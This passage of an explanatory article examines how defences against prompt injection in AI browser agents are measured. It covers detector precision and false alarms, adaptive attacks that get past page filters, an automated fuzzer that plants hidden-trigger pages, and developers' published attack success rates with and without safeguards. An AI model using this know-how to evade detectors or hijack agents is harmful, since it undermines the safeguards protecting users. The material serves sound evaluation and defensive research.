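| WASP warning | 93.7% | 97.4% | 97.2% | 98.7% |
| Worked examples | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| Average of all defences tested | 81.4% | 91.99% | 78.2% | 91.87% |

The averages cover 11 defence configurations for the first agent and 10 for the second. In 16 of these 21 configurations, the fixed attacks already succeeded about as often as with no defence, or more often, so the averages do not show that adaptive attackers defeated 21 working defences.

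Some of the increase came from attacks that were better at persuading the agent. One image classifier flagged none of the fixed attack pages, so the attacker had nothing to evade, yet the compromise rate rose from 89.3% to 95.6% with adaptive attacks. An adaptive test with no defence would have shown how much of the increase to expect from better persuasion alone. SnapGuard provides the clearest evidence that adapting attacks helps them get past a defence, because it stopped most of the fixed attacks but only about a fifth of the adaptive ones.

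The choice of fixed attacks mattered even more for WARD-2B. Zhang and colleagues also tested it on 52 download pages from VPI-Bench, an older benchmark by Cao's team in which pop-ups state the malicious request openly. There it cut the screenshot-only agent's compromise rate from 82.7% to zero. Someone using only fixed attacks could therefore report a compromise rate of either 0% or 91.5% for the same detector and agent, depending on the attacks chosen.

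Recording three outcomes helps show whether a defence stopped an attack or the attack failed on its own. With no defence, the agent that received page elements always reached the attacker's login or permission page, but in 15% of those runs it did nothing there. A tester who measured only compromise with a defence on might have credited the defence with such failures.

These rates apply to the agents tested, not to commercial browser agents, which use much more capable models. They could be higher if the attacker had more than the ten rounds allowed. Switching to either of two other open models did not restore protection. Pages that had compromised Qwen3-VL-8B in at least two of three runs also compromised those models 84% to 95% of the time on average, without further changes.

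### Testing a detector without an agent

Testing a page filter by itself is cheaper, because testers only have to show it attacked and clean pages. The share of attacked pages it flags is called recall, so the bypass rate is 100% minus recall. Precision is the share of flagged pages that really contain an attack. Many studies combine the two in an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

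*BrowseSafe* introduced BrowseSafe-Bench, a set of 14,719 realistic pages for training and testing such filters. Clean pages contain harmless features that resemble attacks, so that a detector cannot succeed just by spotting unusual page code. About half of the 3,680 test pages contain an attack. The table shows results for some detectors, with false alarm rates calculated from the published precision and recall.

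| Detector | F1 | Bypass rate | False alarms on clean pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard-2 (86M) | 0.360 | 78% | 0.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.796 | 34% | 0.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.810 | 13% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, longest reasoning | 0.863 | 20% | 6% |
| BrowseSafe's own detector | 0.904 | 16% | 2% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b have almost the same F1, but Haiku would interrupt the agent on more than a quarter of clean pages, while gpt-oss-safeguard would miss a third of attacks. Few developers would treat them as equivalent. The same problem occurs with newer models. On the HTML pages in *BrowseSafe++*, GPT-6 Astra had a higher F1 than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.916 against 0.865) but flagged 14% of clean pages, while Opus flagged 4%.

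A score averaged over many attacks can also hide a type that always gets through. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 text and image detectors on attacks from six earlier studies. Its text set has 991 attacked passages and 2,707 clean ones. PromptArmor, a detector that used GPT-4o, caught 96% of one group of attacks and none of two others. It caught 28% of all the attacked passages, but its average would have been 43% if every group had counted equally. An attacker can choose attacks from the groups PromptArmor never catches, so neither average describes the protection it offers.

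Detectors also do better on data like their training data. BrowseSafe's F1 fell from 0.905 to 0.788 when its developers tested it on attacks planted in parts of the page that they had left out of the training data. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, found a far larger drop for a detector called PIGuard. With the threshold set each time to allow 1% false alarms, PIGuard caught 95% of the attacks in BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code, but only 2% of those in AgentDojo. Its training data included 1,116 BIPIA examples. None of these contained the exact attacks used in the test, but the training and test attacks came from the same generator.

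### When hostile pages are rare

Precision and F1 also depend on the share of test pages that contain attacks. Suppose one page in 10,000 on the real web is hostile, and a detector has 90% recall and a 1% false alarm rate. Out of a million pages, 100 are hostile and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 clean pages. Of its 10,089 alarms, 90 are real, so its precision is 0.9%.

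The general formula, with π for the share of pages that are hostile, is:

precision = π × recall ÷ (π × recall + (1 − π) × false alarm rate)

On a test set with equal numbers of attacked and clean pages, the same detector would have a precision of 99% and an F1 of 0.94. On the million pages, its F1 would be 0.02, even though its recall and false alarm rate are the same.

The false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.009%, or about one clean page in 11,000, for half of the alarms to be real. By the rule of three, testers would need to run a detector on about 33,000 independent clean pages with no false alarms to show a rate that low.

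*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviews 11 evaluations of detectors that look for signs of hijacking in an agent's record of actions. In the test sets that also included clean samples, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the total. Abbasi and colleagues also tested their own detector, which caught 77% of hijacked runs and wrongly flagged 19% of the others. If 2% of runs were hijacked, it would raise about 12 false alarms for every real one. At that rate, its precision, the share of alarms that are real, would be 11.7% if all the other runs were ordinary but 3.9% if they all resembled attacks, so testers need to describe their clean examples as carefully as their attacks. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) calculates that one detector's precision would fall from 89% to 7% as clean inputs per attack rose from 9 to 999.

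Pages collected from real browsing give some idea of how often a flagged page contains an attack. *BrowseSafe++* started with about 1.1 million distinct pages that a working browser agent had read and that either a classifier or a list of suspicious phrases had flagged. Three language models then judged that 5.3% of these pages contained a planted instruction. This suggests that harmless text often resembles an attack, but the figure is not the classifier's precision, because it includes the phrase matches.

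A filter with low precision can still be useful. The detector in the example stops 90% of hostile pages. A user whose agent reads 100 pages a day would have about one false alarm a day and one real alarm every 111 days. The false alarms may be tolerable if the agent just skips the flagged pages. But if the browser asks the user what to do each time, the user may well be in the habit of clicking "continue" by the time a real attack arrives.

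### False alarms, lost tasks and delay

A defence that blocks every page has a bypass rate of zero, so a bypass rate means little on its own. Testers also need to report at least the false alarm rate, measured at the same threshold. BrowseSafe-Guard has two published thresholds. When it scans pages converted to plain formatted text, one threshold gives a bypass rate of about 6% with false alarms on 7.4% of clean pages, and the other gives a bypass rate of about 16% with false alarms on 0.9%. Quoting the 6% bypass rate alongside the 0.9% false alarm rate would be misleading, because neither threshold achieves both.

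Testers should also say what the detector scans at one time, because false alarms accumulate across scans. When Liu and colleagues combined several text detectors and counted an alarm from any of them, the false alarm rate was 2.5% per user comment. Pages in that part of the test averaged 6.7 comments, so if errors are independent, about 15.5% of clean pages would trigger an alarm. Similarly, a 1% false alarm rate per page gives an 18% chance of at least one false alarm over a 20-page task.

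Liu measured false alarms by carrying out the correct steps for 97 AgentDojo tasks and scanning what each tool returned. The detector ProtectAI v2 flagged 30% of these harmless results, which would have interrupted 69% of the tasks. Another detector, PIGuard, flagged a message confirming a password change. ProtectAI v2 flagged only about 1% of ordinary web pages and emails, so testing on those would not have revealed this problem. Testers therefore need clean examples in the form that the agent receives.

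In AdaptiveVPI, DeAction let through the fewest adaptive attacks on the agent that received page elements, but it raised false alarms in 43 of 60 runs on clean pages, while the page detectors raised none. The 60 runs covered only 20 different pages, three times each, so a detector that raised no false alarms in this test could still have a false alarm rate of several percent.

Zhang and colleagues also retrained WARD-2B on their attack pages. This cut the compromise rate from 87.0% to zero for the agent with page elements and from 91.5% to zero for the other agent. But false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 76.7% and 38.9%, so the detector had mostly learned to flag pop-ups, harmful or not. The zero rates were also measured against fixed attacks.

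The drop in completed tasks measures the harm to users more directly than the share of clean pages flagged. BrowseSafe-Guard flagged 6.9% of clean pages, and the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 97.9% to 91.2%. The flagging rate and the drop are about the same size here, but they can differ because the effect of a blocked page depends on the task. It matters little if the agent can find the information elsewhere, but it may prevent the agent from booking a flight.

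An accurate detector can still be too slow to use. In *BrowseSafe*'s tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically took 23 to 36 seconds to check a page, compared with about two seconds for GPT-5 and less than one for BrowseSafe's own detector. At 30 seconds a page, checking 20 pages one after another would add ten minutes to a task. BrowseSafe reduces the wait by scanning pages while the agent plans its next step, so testers should measure the time added to the whole task as well as the time per scan.

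### Testing with safeguards on and off

Some developers publish attack success rates with and without their safeguards. Such a comparison needs runs on both attacked and clean pages, each with the safeguard on and off. *BrowseSafe++* reports this comparison for BrowseSafe-Guard on the same 1,024 tasks.

| | Detector off | Detector on |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success on the first attempt | 4.0% | 1.4% |
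| Attack success within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| Attack success within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| Average attempts, with failures counted as 64 | 9.7 | 17.0 |
| Ordinary tasks completed on clean pages | 97.9% | 91.2% |

The detector cut attack success by two-thirds on the first attempt but by only a tenth after 64 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6's safeguards also helped less at 200 attempts than at one. The detector mainly delayed attackers who could practise, and about one ordinary task in 15 was lost when it was in use.

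The attacker searched for attacks separately against each version of the agent, with the same number of attempts and the same starting information. Developing attacks with the detector off and then replaying them with it on would have measured only how well it stops attacks not designed to evade it.

For fixed attacks, testers can do less work by letting the safeguard record its verdict without stopping the run. They then learn, for every attack, whether the safeguard would have caught it and whether the agent obeyed it. In the earlier example, this would give an actual count of compromises instead of a range of 0 to 10. Zhang and colleagues similarly recorded runs without any detector, then worked out where each detector would have ended them. Because they compared all the detectors on the same runs, chance differences in the agent's behaviour could not affect the comparison.

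But this method cannot show what the agent does after a block. In *BrowseSafe++*, the agent continued its task after the detector replaced a page, and 14 of the 862 successful attacks happened even though the detector had blocked the page. Only live runs can reveal such cases, or show whether the agent recovers and finishes the user's task.

When an agent has several safeguards, testers should also switch each one off in turn. Suppose a page filter and an action check each stop 90% of the attacks that would hijack the unprotected agent. The share of those attacks that gets past both could be anywhere from 0% to 10%, so testers can't rely on multiplying the two bypass rates, which gives 1%. If both safeguards miss the same attacks, the share is 10%, and the second safeguard adds delay and false alarms without stopping any more attacks.

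## Checking the numbers in a published browser-agent study

A reader who can't rerun a test can still check whether its published numbers agree with each other and with the surrounding text. *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers* (Cohen, 2025) describes a program that attacks browser agents automatically. According to the abstract, the browsers tested failed in 58% to 74% of cases by the tenth iteration. The paper is worth checking because Cohen prints the formulas and settings, and other people have repeated the 58% to 74% figure.

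### How the fuzzer works

A fuzzer feeds software automatically varied inputs to find one that breaks it. In Cohen's fuzzer, the inputs are web pages and the software is an AI agent that reads them. The agent counts as broken if it follows instructions on the page.

The fuzzer starts with 248 page templates. In about 30% of iterations, it picks one at random and uses it unchanged. In the rest, it favours templates that have worked before, and a language model rewrites the chosen one using the results of the five latest attempts. The fuzzer then opens the page in a fresh browser tab and starts the agent. Every page contains a trigger, such as a hidden link, and a script records a success if the agent clicks it. Each iteration takes 10 to 13 seconds.

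Cohen compares Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3.3 70B and an unnamed "advanced" model as attack writers. Over 100 iterations each, they succeed 5, 8 and 15 times, respectively. Cohen calls these results example data and describes the target as a simplified test agent.

### Where the 58% to 74% comes from

The body of the paper gives the 58% to 74% success rates in a table of two browsers and four browser extensions, all unnamed. The caption describes the table as an illustrative model with projected rates, so the figures don't record attacks on six products. Cohen later explains that the test agent was "an in-house simulation" and that the results do not reflect the security of any particular product.

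Other sentences in the paper read like reports of real tests. Cohen writes that simple attacks set off filters "in all tested AI browsers and assistants", and that the ease of compromising these products puts millions of users at immediate risk. A reader who saw the abstract and those sentences but skipped the caption would wrongly conclude that the results came from real tests.

Later accounts leave out the caption's warning. Seraphic, the browser security company that Cohen co-founded, lists the 58% to 74% range under "Key Findings" in its post *How To Uncover Prompt Injection Vulnerabilities with In-Browser AI Fuzzer*. A reading list from Ohio State University's NLP group also presents this range as a result. In *Building Browser Agents*, Vardanyan (2025) cites Cohen's paper as evidence that prompt injection still works on AI browsers after several rounds of mitigation.

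Promptfoo's *AI Browser Indirect Injection* (2025), an entry in a database of language-model vulnerabilities, is more careful. It notes that the findings come from the paper alone and that nobody has documented an independent reproduction. But it lists GPT-4 and the two Llama models as the models evaluated, although the Llama models wrote the attacks and were not the targets.

Cohen also doesn't say what the 58% to 74% is a share of. The best attack writer succeeded in 15% of iterations. If iterations were independent, ten of them would produce at least one success about 80% of the time. So 58% to 74% would be very high as the share of iterations that succeeded, but ordinary as the share of scenarios with at least one success in ten iterations.

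### The evasion curve

Cohen gives a formula for how quickly the fuzzer learns to get past a defence:

evasion rate at iteration i = 1 − e^(−0.23 × i) × initial defence

The initial defence is the share of simple attacks that a product blocks at the start. All six products start at 100%. The table compares the formula's results with the rates it is supposed to describe.

| Iteration | Projected rates for the six products | Rate from the formula |
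|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% to 8% | 50% |
| 5 | 19% to 31% | 68% |
| 10 | 58% to 74% | 90% |

Cohen calls 0.23 an empirical value but gives no data for it, and no value makes the formula fit the projected rates. Those rates average 3% at iteration 3 and 67% at iteration 10, but a value that gives 67% at iteration 10 gives 28% at iteration 3. The formula always rises fastest at the start, whereas the projected rates barely change for three iterations and then climb steeply.

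The projections also include an unprotected baseline whose figures seem to conflict. It blocks 35% of simple attacks, so 65% get through, yet only 42% of attacks succeed at iteration 3, by which point they should have improved. Both figures could be right if many attacks get through but fail to persuade the agent. Cohen doesn't say whether "blocked" and "failed" mean different things.

### The rates for individual features

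Seraphic's post gives attack success rates of 73% for page summaries and 71% for answering questions about a page. In the paper's analysis of browser features, a table by Cohen rates both risks "very high". He bases the ratings on how much page content each feature reads and how much damage an attack could do. The analysis reports no attack attempts or successes, so neither percentage can be calculated from it.

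Cohen also writes that the fuzzer could get 67% of AI navigation assistants to suggest an attacker's address, but doesn't say how many assistants there were. If it was two out of three, the 95% Wilson interval is 21% to 94%. If it was 67 out of 100, the interval is 57% to 75%.

### Is the advanced model 3.3 times faster?

The first success came at iteration 23 for Llama 3.1 and iteration 7 for the advanced model. Cohen divides 23 by 7 and concludes that the advanced model finds its first success 3.3 times faster, but each count comes from a single run.

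If every iteration has the same independent chance p of success, the wait for the first success averages 1 ÷ p iterations, with a standard deviation of √(1 − p) ÷ p. At Llama 3.1's success rate of 5%, the wait averages 20 iterations with a standard deviation of 19.5. At the advanced model's 15%, it averages 6.7 with a standard deviation of 6.1. Waits of 23 and 7 iterations are close to these averages, so they provide almost no information beyond the success rates.

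The times to first success are also weak evidence of which model is faster. With these success rates, Llama 3.1 would get its first success before the advanced model in about 22% of repeats. If two models each had a 10% success rate, one would take at least 3.3 times as long as the other to get its first success about 41% of the time.

Conventional fuzzers vary just as much. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) compared two of them, AFL and AFLFast, on the same program. One run of AFL found just over 1,200 inputs that crashed the program, and one run of AFLFast found about 800. Over 30 runs of each, the medians were 400 for AFL and about 1,250 for AFLFast.

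"Faster" here also refers to iterations, not time. The advanced model takes longer to write each page, so its iterations average 12.9 seconds, compared with 10.6 for Llama 3.1. Measured in time, Llama 3.1 took 2.7 times as long to reach its first success, about 244 seconds compared with about 90 for the advanced model.

### Checking the counts

Cohen suggests a chi-square test of whether the three attack writers differ, and says that it could give a value of 8.47 with p below 0.05. The test compares the observed successes (5, 8 and 15) with the 9.33 that each model would have if all three were equally good. The printed formula squares each difference, divides it by 9.33 and adds up the results:

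(18.78 + 1.78 + 32.11) ÷ 9.33 = 5.64

This value corresponds to p = 0.06, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. But the formula leaves out the failed attempts, which the test should include. Adding them raises the value to 6.22 and lowers p to about 0.045, so Cohen's conclusion still holds, but only narrowly. A value of 8.47 would have given p = 0.014. Even 0.045 probably overstates the evidence, because the test assumes that attempts are independent, and this fuzzer learns from earlier ones.

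Cohen also divides the 28 successes by type of attack, giving shares of 42%, 23%, 18%, 12% and 5%. One success is 3.6% of the total and two are 7.1%, so 5% is impossible. The 12% and 23% shares are also impossible, because 12% falls between three and four successes and 23% between six and seven.

A third check compares the running totals of successes with the iteration of the first success. Cohen gives five totals for each model, and Llama 3.1's are 1, 1, 2, 2 and 5. Five totals over 100 iterations suggest a count after every 20. If so, Llama 3.1 had a success by iteration 20, but its first success supposedly came at iteration 23.

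Cohen reports that rewriting templates raised the advanced model's success rate by 47%. This figure is very unstable because it depends on how only 15 successes were split between rewritten and unchanged templates. Suppose 30 of the 100 iterations used unchanged templates. If three of the successes came from those iterations and 12 from rewritten templates, the gain would be 71%. With one more success from unchanged templates and one fewer from rewritten ones, it would be 18%.

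The errors show that nobody should quote these figures as measurements. Since Cohen presents them as example data, the errors are not evidence about the security of any real browser.

### What the paper does well

The fuzzer scores attacks by the agent's actions, so a warning about an attack isn't counted as obedience. It runs in a real browser, so it can test how an agent handles hidden elements and pages that change after loading. Seraphic offers the tool free to the public, so other researchers can try it on real products.

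Cohen also disclosed what undermines the headline figure, labeling the illustrative tables in their captions and stating in the text that the agent was simulated and the results were preliminary. The general idea that agents resist simple attacks better than adaptive ones is also sound, as *BrowseSafe++* found with an actual agent.

The claim of zero false positives would need support from control pages. Cohen mentions that simple agents in early runs would click anything labelled as a button. An agent like that could also set off a visible trigger on a control page.

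### Questions to ask of any report

- What did the testers attack? Look for the product's name, its version and the date. A simulated agent can show that a testing tool works, but it can't show how secure a product is.
- Did they measure the headline number? Follow it from the abstract to the table it came from, and read the caption.
- What is the number a share of? A percentage with no count of attempts, scenarios or products can't be checked or given a confidence interval.
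- Could whole numbers of successes produce the percentages? With a small total, this takes a minute to work out.
- How many complete searches lie behind each comparison? A hundred iterations of one search provide only one time to first success.
- Is there a newer version? Researchers can revise a paper after posting it, and a revision may replace projections with measurements. Anyone quoting a figure should say which version it came from.

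### What a sound rerun would need

A rerun should attack named versions of real products, using dummy accounts and websites that the testers control. *SoK* (2024), a review of 150 fuzzing papers, shows why versions matter. It reran a fuzzer whose developers had reported that it covered 16% to 33% more code than a rival. In the rerun, the fuzzer covered 2% to 12% less code than the rival, perhaps because the original comparison used an outdated version of the rival.

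Testers should restart the whole search many times for each product and attack writer. *SoK* recommends at least ten trials. *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (2026) found that cutting trials from 20 to five barely changed its comparisons of conventional fuzzers. Five may be too few when a language model writes the attacks, because its output also varies from run to run. *FuzzAgent* (2026), which uses language models to write the code that connects a fuzzer to its target, accounts for this variation by generating the code five times and fuzzing each version five times, for a total of 25 runs.

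The number of searches needed depends on how large a difference testers want to detect. If the chance of success stays constant, testers need about 13 searches per attack writer for an 80% chance of detecting a threefold difference in average waiting time, and about 33 for a twofold difference. Searches that end without a success should stay in the results as censored observations.

The rerun also needs a version of the fuzzer that writes new pages without seeing earlier results, to test whether the fuzzer improves by learning from those results or just by making more attempts. *SoK* describes an award-winning fuzzer that used an evolutionary algorithm to choose how to alter its inputs. When the reviewers replaced the algorithm with random choices, they found no significant difference in performance.

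Testers should also group successes that exploit the same weakness. Klees and colleagues found that 57,142 crashing inputs that AFL's method had counted as unique came from nine bugs.

Finally, other people need enough material to repeat the work. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) audited six studies of attacks on computer-using agents. By Saban's count, four had tested models that were no longer available and had not released their attack texts, so nobody could reproduce their results exactly. Testers can't stop developers from retiring models, but they can share the attack texts, or the program that writes them, with other researchers.

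Saban's own test is a good model for reporting. No handwritten attack succeeded in 140 runs against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and Saban gives the exact upper limit of 2.6% on the success rate. Saban also reports the raw count, two successes in 158 runs, before excluding a banking task whose correct answer had changed during the experiment. The same software recorded 17 successes in 276 simpler runs against the older Claude Sonnet 4, so it could detect a successful attack.

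Rerunning Cohen's study on this scale would be practical, since it would take about a week on one computer. Ten searches of 100 iterations for each pairing of six products with three attack writers come to 18,000 iterations, or about 57 hours at the speeds Cohen reports. Another 18,000 iterations without feedback and 18,000 on control pages would triple that time.

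## Comparing the figures that AI developers publish

When Anthropic releases a model, it publishes a system card, a long report on the model's abilities and risks. Recent cards include success rates for attacks on browser agents. These rates come from actual attacks on the models, unlike Cohen's projections. But Anthropic has changed the test so often that a lower rate in a newer card does not always mean a safer agent.

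Anthropic's tests of computer use show how much results for the same model can depend on the test method. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, had never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, even with 200 attempts per scenario and no safeguards. Anthropic said it would develop stronger attacks. In the February 2026 test described earlier, Shade succeeded against the same model in 78.6% of scenarios.

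### Anthropic's browser results

The table combines Anthropic's browser results from November 2025 with those in three system cards from 2026. Each percentage is the share of attempts that succeeded. The number in brackets is how many scenarios had at least one successful attempt.

| Date | Attacker | Scenarios | Attempts in each | Model | Without safeguards | With the newest safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
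| November 2025 | Automated, adaptive | Not stated | 100 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| June 2026 | Professional testers | 129 | 10 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.7% (98) | 1.16% (7) |
| June 2026 | Professional testers | 129 | 10 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% (81) | 0.08% (1) |
| June 2026 | Professional testers | 129 | 10 | Claude Mythos Preview | 5.9% (19) | 0% (0) |
| June 2026 | Professional testers | 129 | 10 | Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% (71) | 0% (0) |
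| July 2026 | Professional testers | 129 | 10 | Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% (11) | 0% (0) |
| July 2026 | Professional testers | 129 | 10 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% (9) | 0% (0) |
| September 2026 | Professional testers | 110 | 10 | Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% (18) | 0.09% (1) |
| September 2026 | Professional testers | 110 | 10 | Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% (7) | 0% (0) |
| September 2026 | Professional testers | 110 | 10 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% (2) | 0% (0) |
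| September 2026 | Professional testers | 110 | 10 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% (10) | 0% (0) |

The 2026 rows are for models with extended thinking switched on. The table does not cover later models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 or the two that Anthropic announced on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the system card for those two models also has a section on prompt injection.

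An agent can look safer when a developer reports the percentage of attempts that succeed rather than the percentage of scenarios in which the attacker succeeds. In June, Anthropic reported that 31.5% of attack attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% succeeded with the safeguards then in use. The attacker succeeded in 63% of scenarios without safeguards and 4% with them. The table shows 0.08% instead of 0.5% because it gives the result for an updated set of safeguards, which Anthropic was still planning to deploy.

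Counting successful attempts and counting compromised scenarios can also give different impressions of how models compare. In July, attempts succeeded four times as often against Opus 5 as against Sonnet 5, but the number of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded was almost the same, 11 for Opus 5 and 9 for Sonnet 5. Within those scenarios, about four in ten attempts succeeded against Opus 5 and just over one in ten against Sonnet 5. An attacker with only one attempt would do better against Opus 5, while one who can keep trying would do about equally well against either.

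### Which rows are comparable

Every model in a given test faced the same scenarios, so rows from one test are comparable. The June and July rows are probably comparable with each other too. Anthropic's July card gives exactly the same results for Opus 4.8 as in June, both with thinking (81 scenarios) and without it (60). A new test would be unlikely to reproduce both results, so Anthropic evidently reused the earlier ones.

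The July runs used Claude Cowork, one of Anthropic's agent products, but Anthropic does not name the software it used in June. A change of software might explain some of the drop from 81 scenarios for Opus 4.8 to 11 for Opus 5, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

Anthropic's September results are comparable only with each other. They come from 110 scenarios, with attacks first developed against Claude Opus 4.7. The attack success rate was 2.64% for Fable 5.1 and 2.09% for Opus 5. Attacks succeeded in ten scenarios against Fable 5.1 and seven against Opus 5, a difference that chance could easily explain, so the test doesn't show which model is safer. Comparing Fable 5.1's September rate with Opus 5's July rate of 3.70% would wrongly suggest that Fable 5.1 was harder to attack.

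Attack success rates can differ widely between tests of the same model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards against misuse, yet attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded 29.7% of the time in June and attacks on Fable 5 succeeded 6.04% of the time in September. Fable 5 passes some requests to Opus 4.8, but Opus 4.8 did no better than Mythos 5 in June, so most of the drop probably came from the new scenarios or other changes to the test.

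The November 2025 row is not comparable with the others. Its attacker was a program that tried and combined known techniques, and its judge was a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic says the judge rarely missed a real success but sometimes counted a failure as one. Some of the 1.4% may therefore be false successes. Since June, a program built into each scenario has checked whether the attack worked.

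Even within the November test, the rates with the new safeguards were too close to rank the models. Anthropic measured 1.4% for Opus 4.5 and 1.9% for Sonnet 4.5. Its chart shows about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts per result, too few to establish a difference of half a percentage point even if every attempt were independent. The test did include more than a handful of scenarios, since each had at most 100 attempts and 3,200 attempts would therefore require at least 32.

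### Attackers and thinking modes

A low attack success rate may reflect a weak attacker. The strongest evidence for this comes from coding, where Anthropic used two versions of Shade on the same 40 scenarios in September. Against Opus 5 with thinking, the older version succeeded in 2.68% of attempts, and at least once in 27 of the scenarios. The newer version, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93% of attempts, and at least once in all 40 scenarios. Safeguards that scan incoming content cut the newer version's rate to 18.21%, but it still succeeded at least once in every scenario.

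Gray Swan had trained both versions of Shade on the scenarios used in the test, so neither rate shows how well Shade would do on unfamiliar ones. Anthropic calls the newer version a stress test and expects real attackers to succeed less often. Still, an agent that looked fairly robust against one attacker failed almost every time against another. The browser table doesn't include an attacker equivalent to the newer version of Shade.

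Extended thinking also affects attack success rates, raising them in some tests and lowering them in others. In the June browser test, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time with extended thinking and 17.8% without it. In coding, they succeeded 7.03% of the time with it and 17.44% without it. A card that reports only one mode may therefore overstate or understate a model's resistance to attack.

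Testers can also mislabel the mode. Gray Swan discovered that some runs it had recorded as "without thinking" had used thinking because a default setting had changed. In July, Anthropic had reported that 0.39% of "without thinking" attempts against Opus 5 in computer use succeeded, with successes in one of 14 scenarios. The corrected figures in September were 3.57% and four scenarios.

### When an older model answers

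Anthropic also runs classifiers that look for requests about hacking or biology. When one flags a request to Fable 5.1, an older model answers instead. Anthropic included these model switches in its prompt injection tests for the first time in September, because users experience them.

In the browser test, 11% of the attempts on Fable 5.1 switched to Opus 4.8 and 5% to Opus 5. These attempts produced 21 of the 29 successes, 20 of them against Opus 4.8. Attacks succeeded in about 17% of the attempts that switched to Opus 4.8 and about 0.9% of those that stayed with Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1's rate might have been different if it had handled every attempt, because classifiers determined which attempts switched, and those may have included unusually strong attacks.

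Coding results suggest that a safeguard against misuse can make an agent easier to hijack. Between July and September, the older Shade attacker's success rate against Opus 5 with thinking rose from 0.56% to 2.68%, and it broke 27 of 40 scenarios, up from 13. In the September test, the safeguard switched 57% of the requests meant for Opus 5 to Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5, whose requests were never switched, stayed at about 0.3%, so the switching probably caused the increase.

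The attack success rate that includes switching between models is the relevant one for users, because an attacker doesn't care which model is compromised. But it is a poor measure of whether Fable 5.1 resists attacks better than its predecessors, because older models account for most of the successful attacks.

### Zero successes in 129 scenarios

In July, The Decoder reported that Opus 5 might have solved prompt injection in browsers, because no attack had succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios. Opus 5 was running with auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards. Auto mode uses probes that scan incoming content for planted instructions, and a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

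The rule of three gives an upper 95% confidence limit of about 2.3% on the attack success rate when there are zero successes in 129 scenarios. This limit applies to that attacker and similar scenarios. For zero successes in 110 scenarios, the limit is 2.7%. Treating all 1,290 attempts as independent would wrongly lower the first limit to 0.23%.

That no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 with auto mode is also better evidence about auto mode than about the model. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 81 of the same scenarios against Opus 4.8, 71 against Mythos 5 and 11 against Opus 5. With auto mode, they succeeded in one against Opus 4.8 and none against Mythos 5, so auto mode stopped nearly all the attacks even on models that were much easier to compromise. The fall from 81 scenarios to 11 without safeguards is better evidence that Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8.

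The same safeguards can protect one model better than another. In June, the safeguards then in use cut the attack success rate from 31.5% to 0.5% for Opus 4.8, but only from 29.7% to 6.5% for Mythos 5. A bypass rate measured with one model may therefore not apply to the next. Anthropic developed the updated safeguards in response to this result.

It is less clear how hard the attackers tried to beat auto mode. The September attacks were written against Opus 4.7 and then reused, so they were not revised to get past auto mode. Anthropic describes the July test as adaptive, but does not say whether the testers could revise their attacks after auto mode stopped them. Nasr's team broke most of the defences it tested by making this kind of revision, so a test without it cannot answer the most important question, which is whether auto mode stops attackers who adapt to it.

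Anthropic argues that the probes and the classifier fail independently because the probes act on incoming content and the classifier acts on outgoing actions. The browser results can't confirm this, because they cover only two setups, one with all the safeguards and one with none. Cowork users who leave auto mode off still have the probes, so neither column describes their protection. The results also omit auto mode's false alarm rate and how many ordinary tasks it interrupts.

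### The Gray Swan benchmark

Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark allows comparisons between developers. It replaced an older benchmark, also built from competition attacks, that no longer distinguished between Claude models. Single attempts on the older benchmark succeeded 0.1% of the time against each of Mythos 5, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8.

The new benchmark grew out of the public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Gray Swan built it with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several model developers. The first version had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked on several models. The scenarios cover coding, computer use and other software tools, so the benchmark is not a direct test of browser agents.

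The table shows the July and September cards' figures for the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. A dash means there is no figure to compare.

| Model | Developer | July, 28 scenarios | September, 37 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | – | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 (July), Claude Fable 5 (September) | Anthropic | 2.6% | 6.5% |
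| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% | – |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google | – | 9.2% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% | – |
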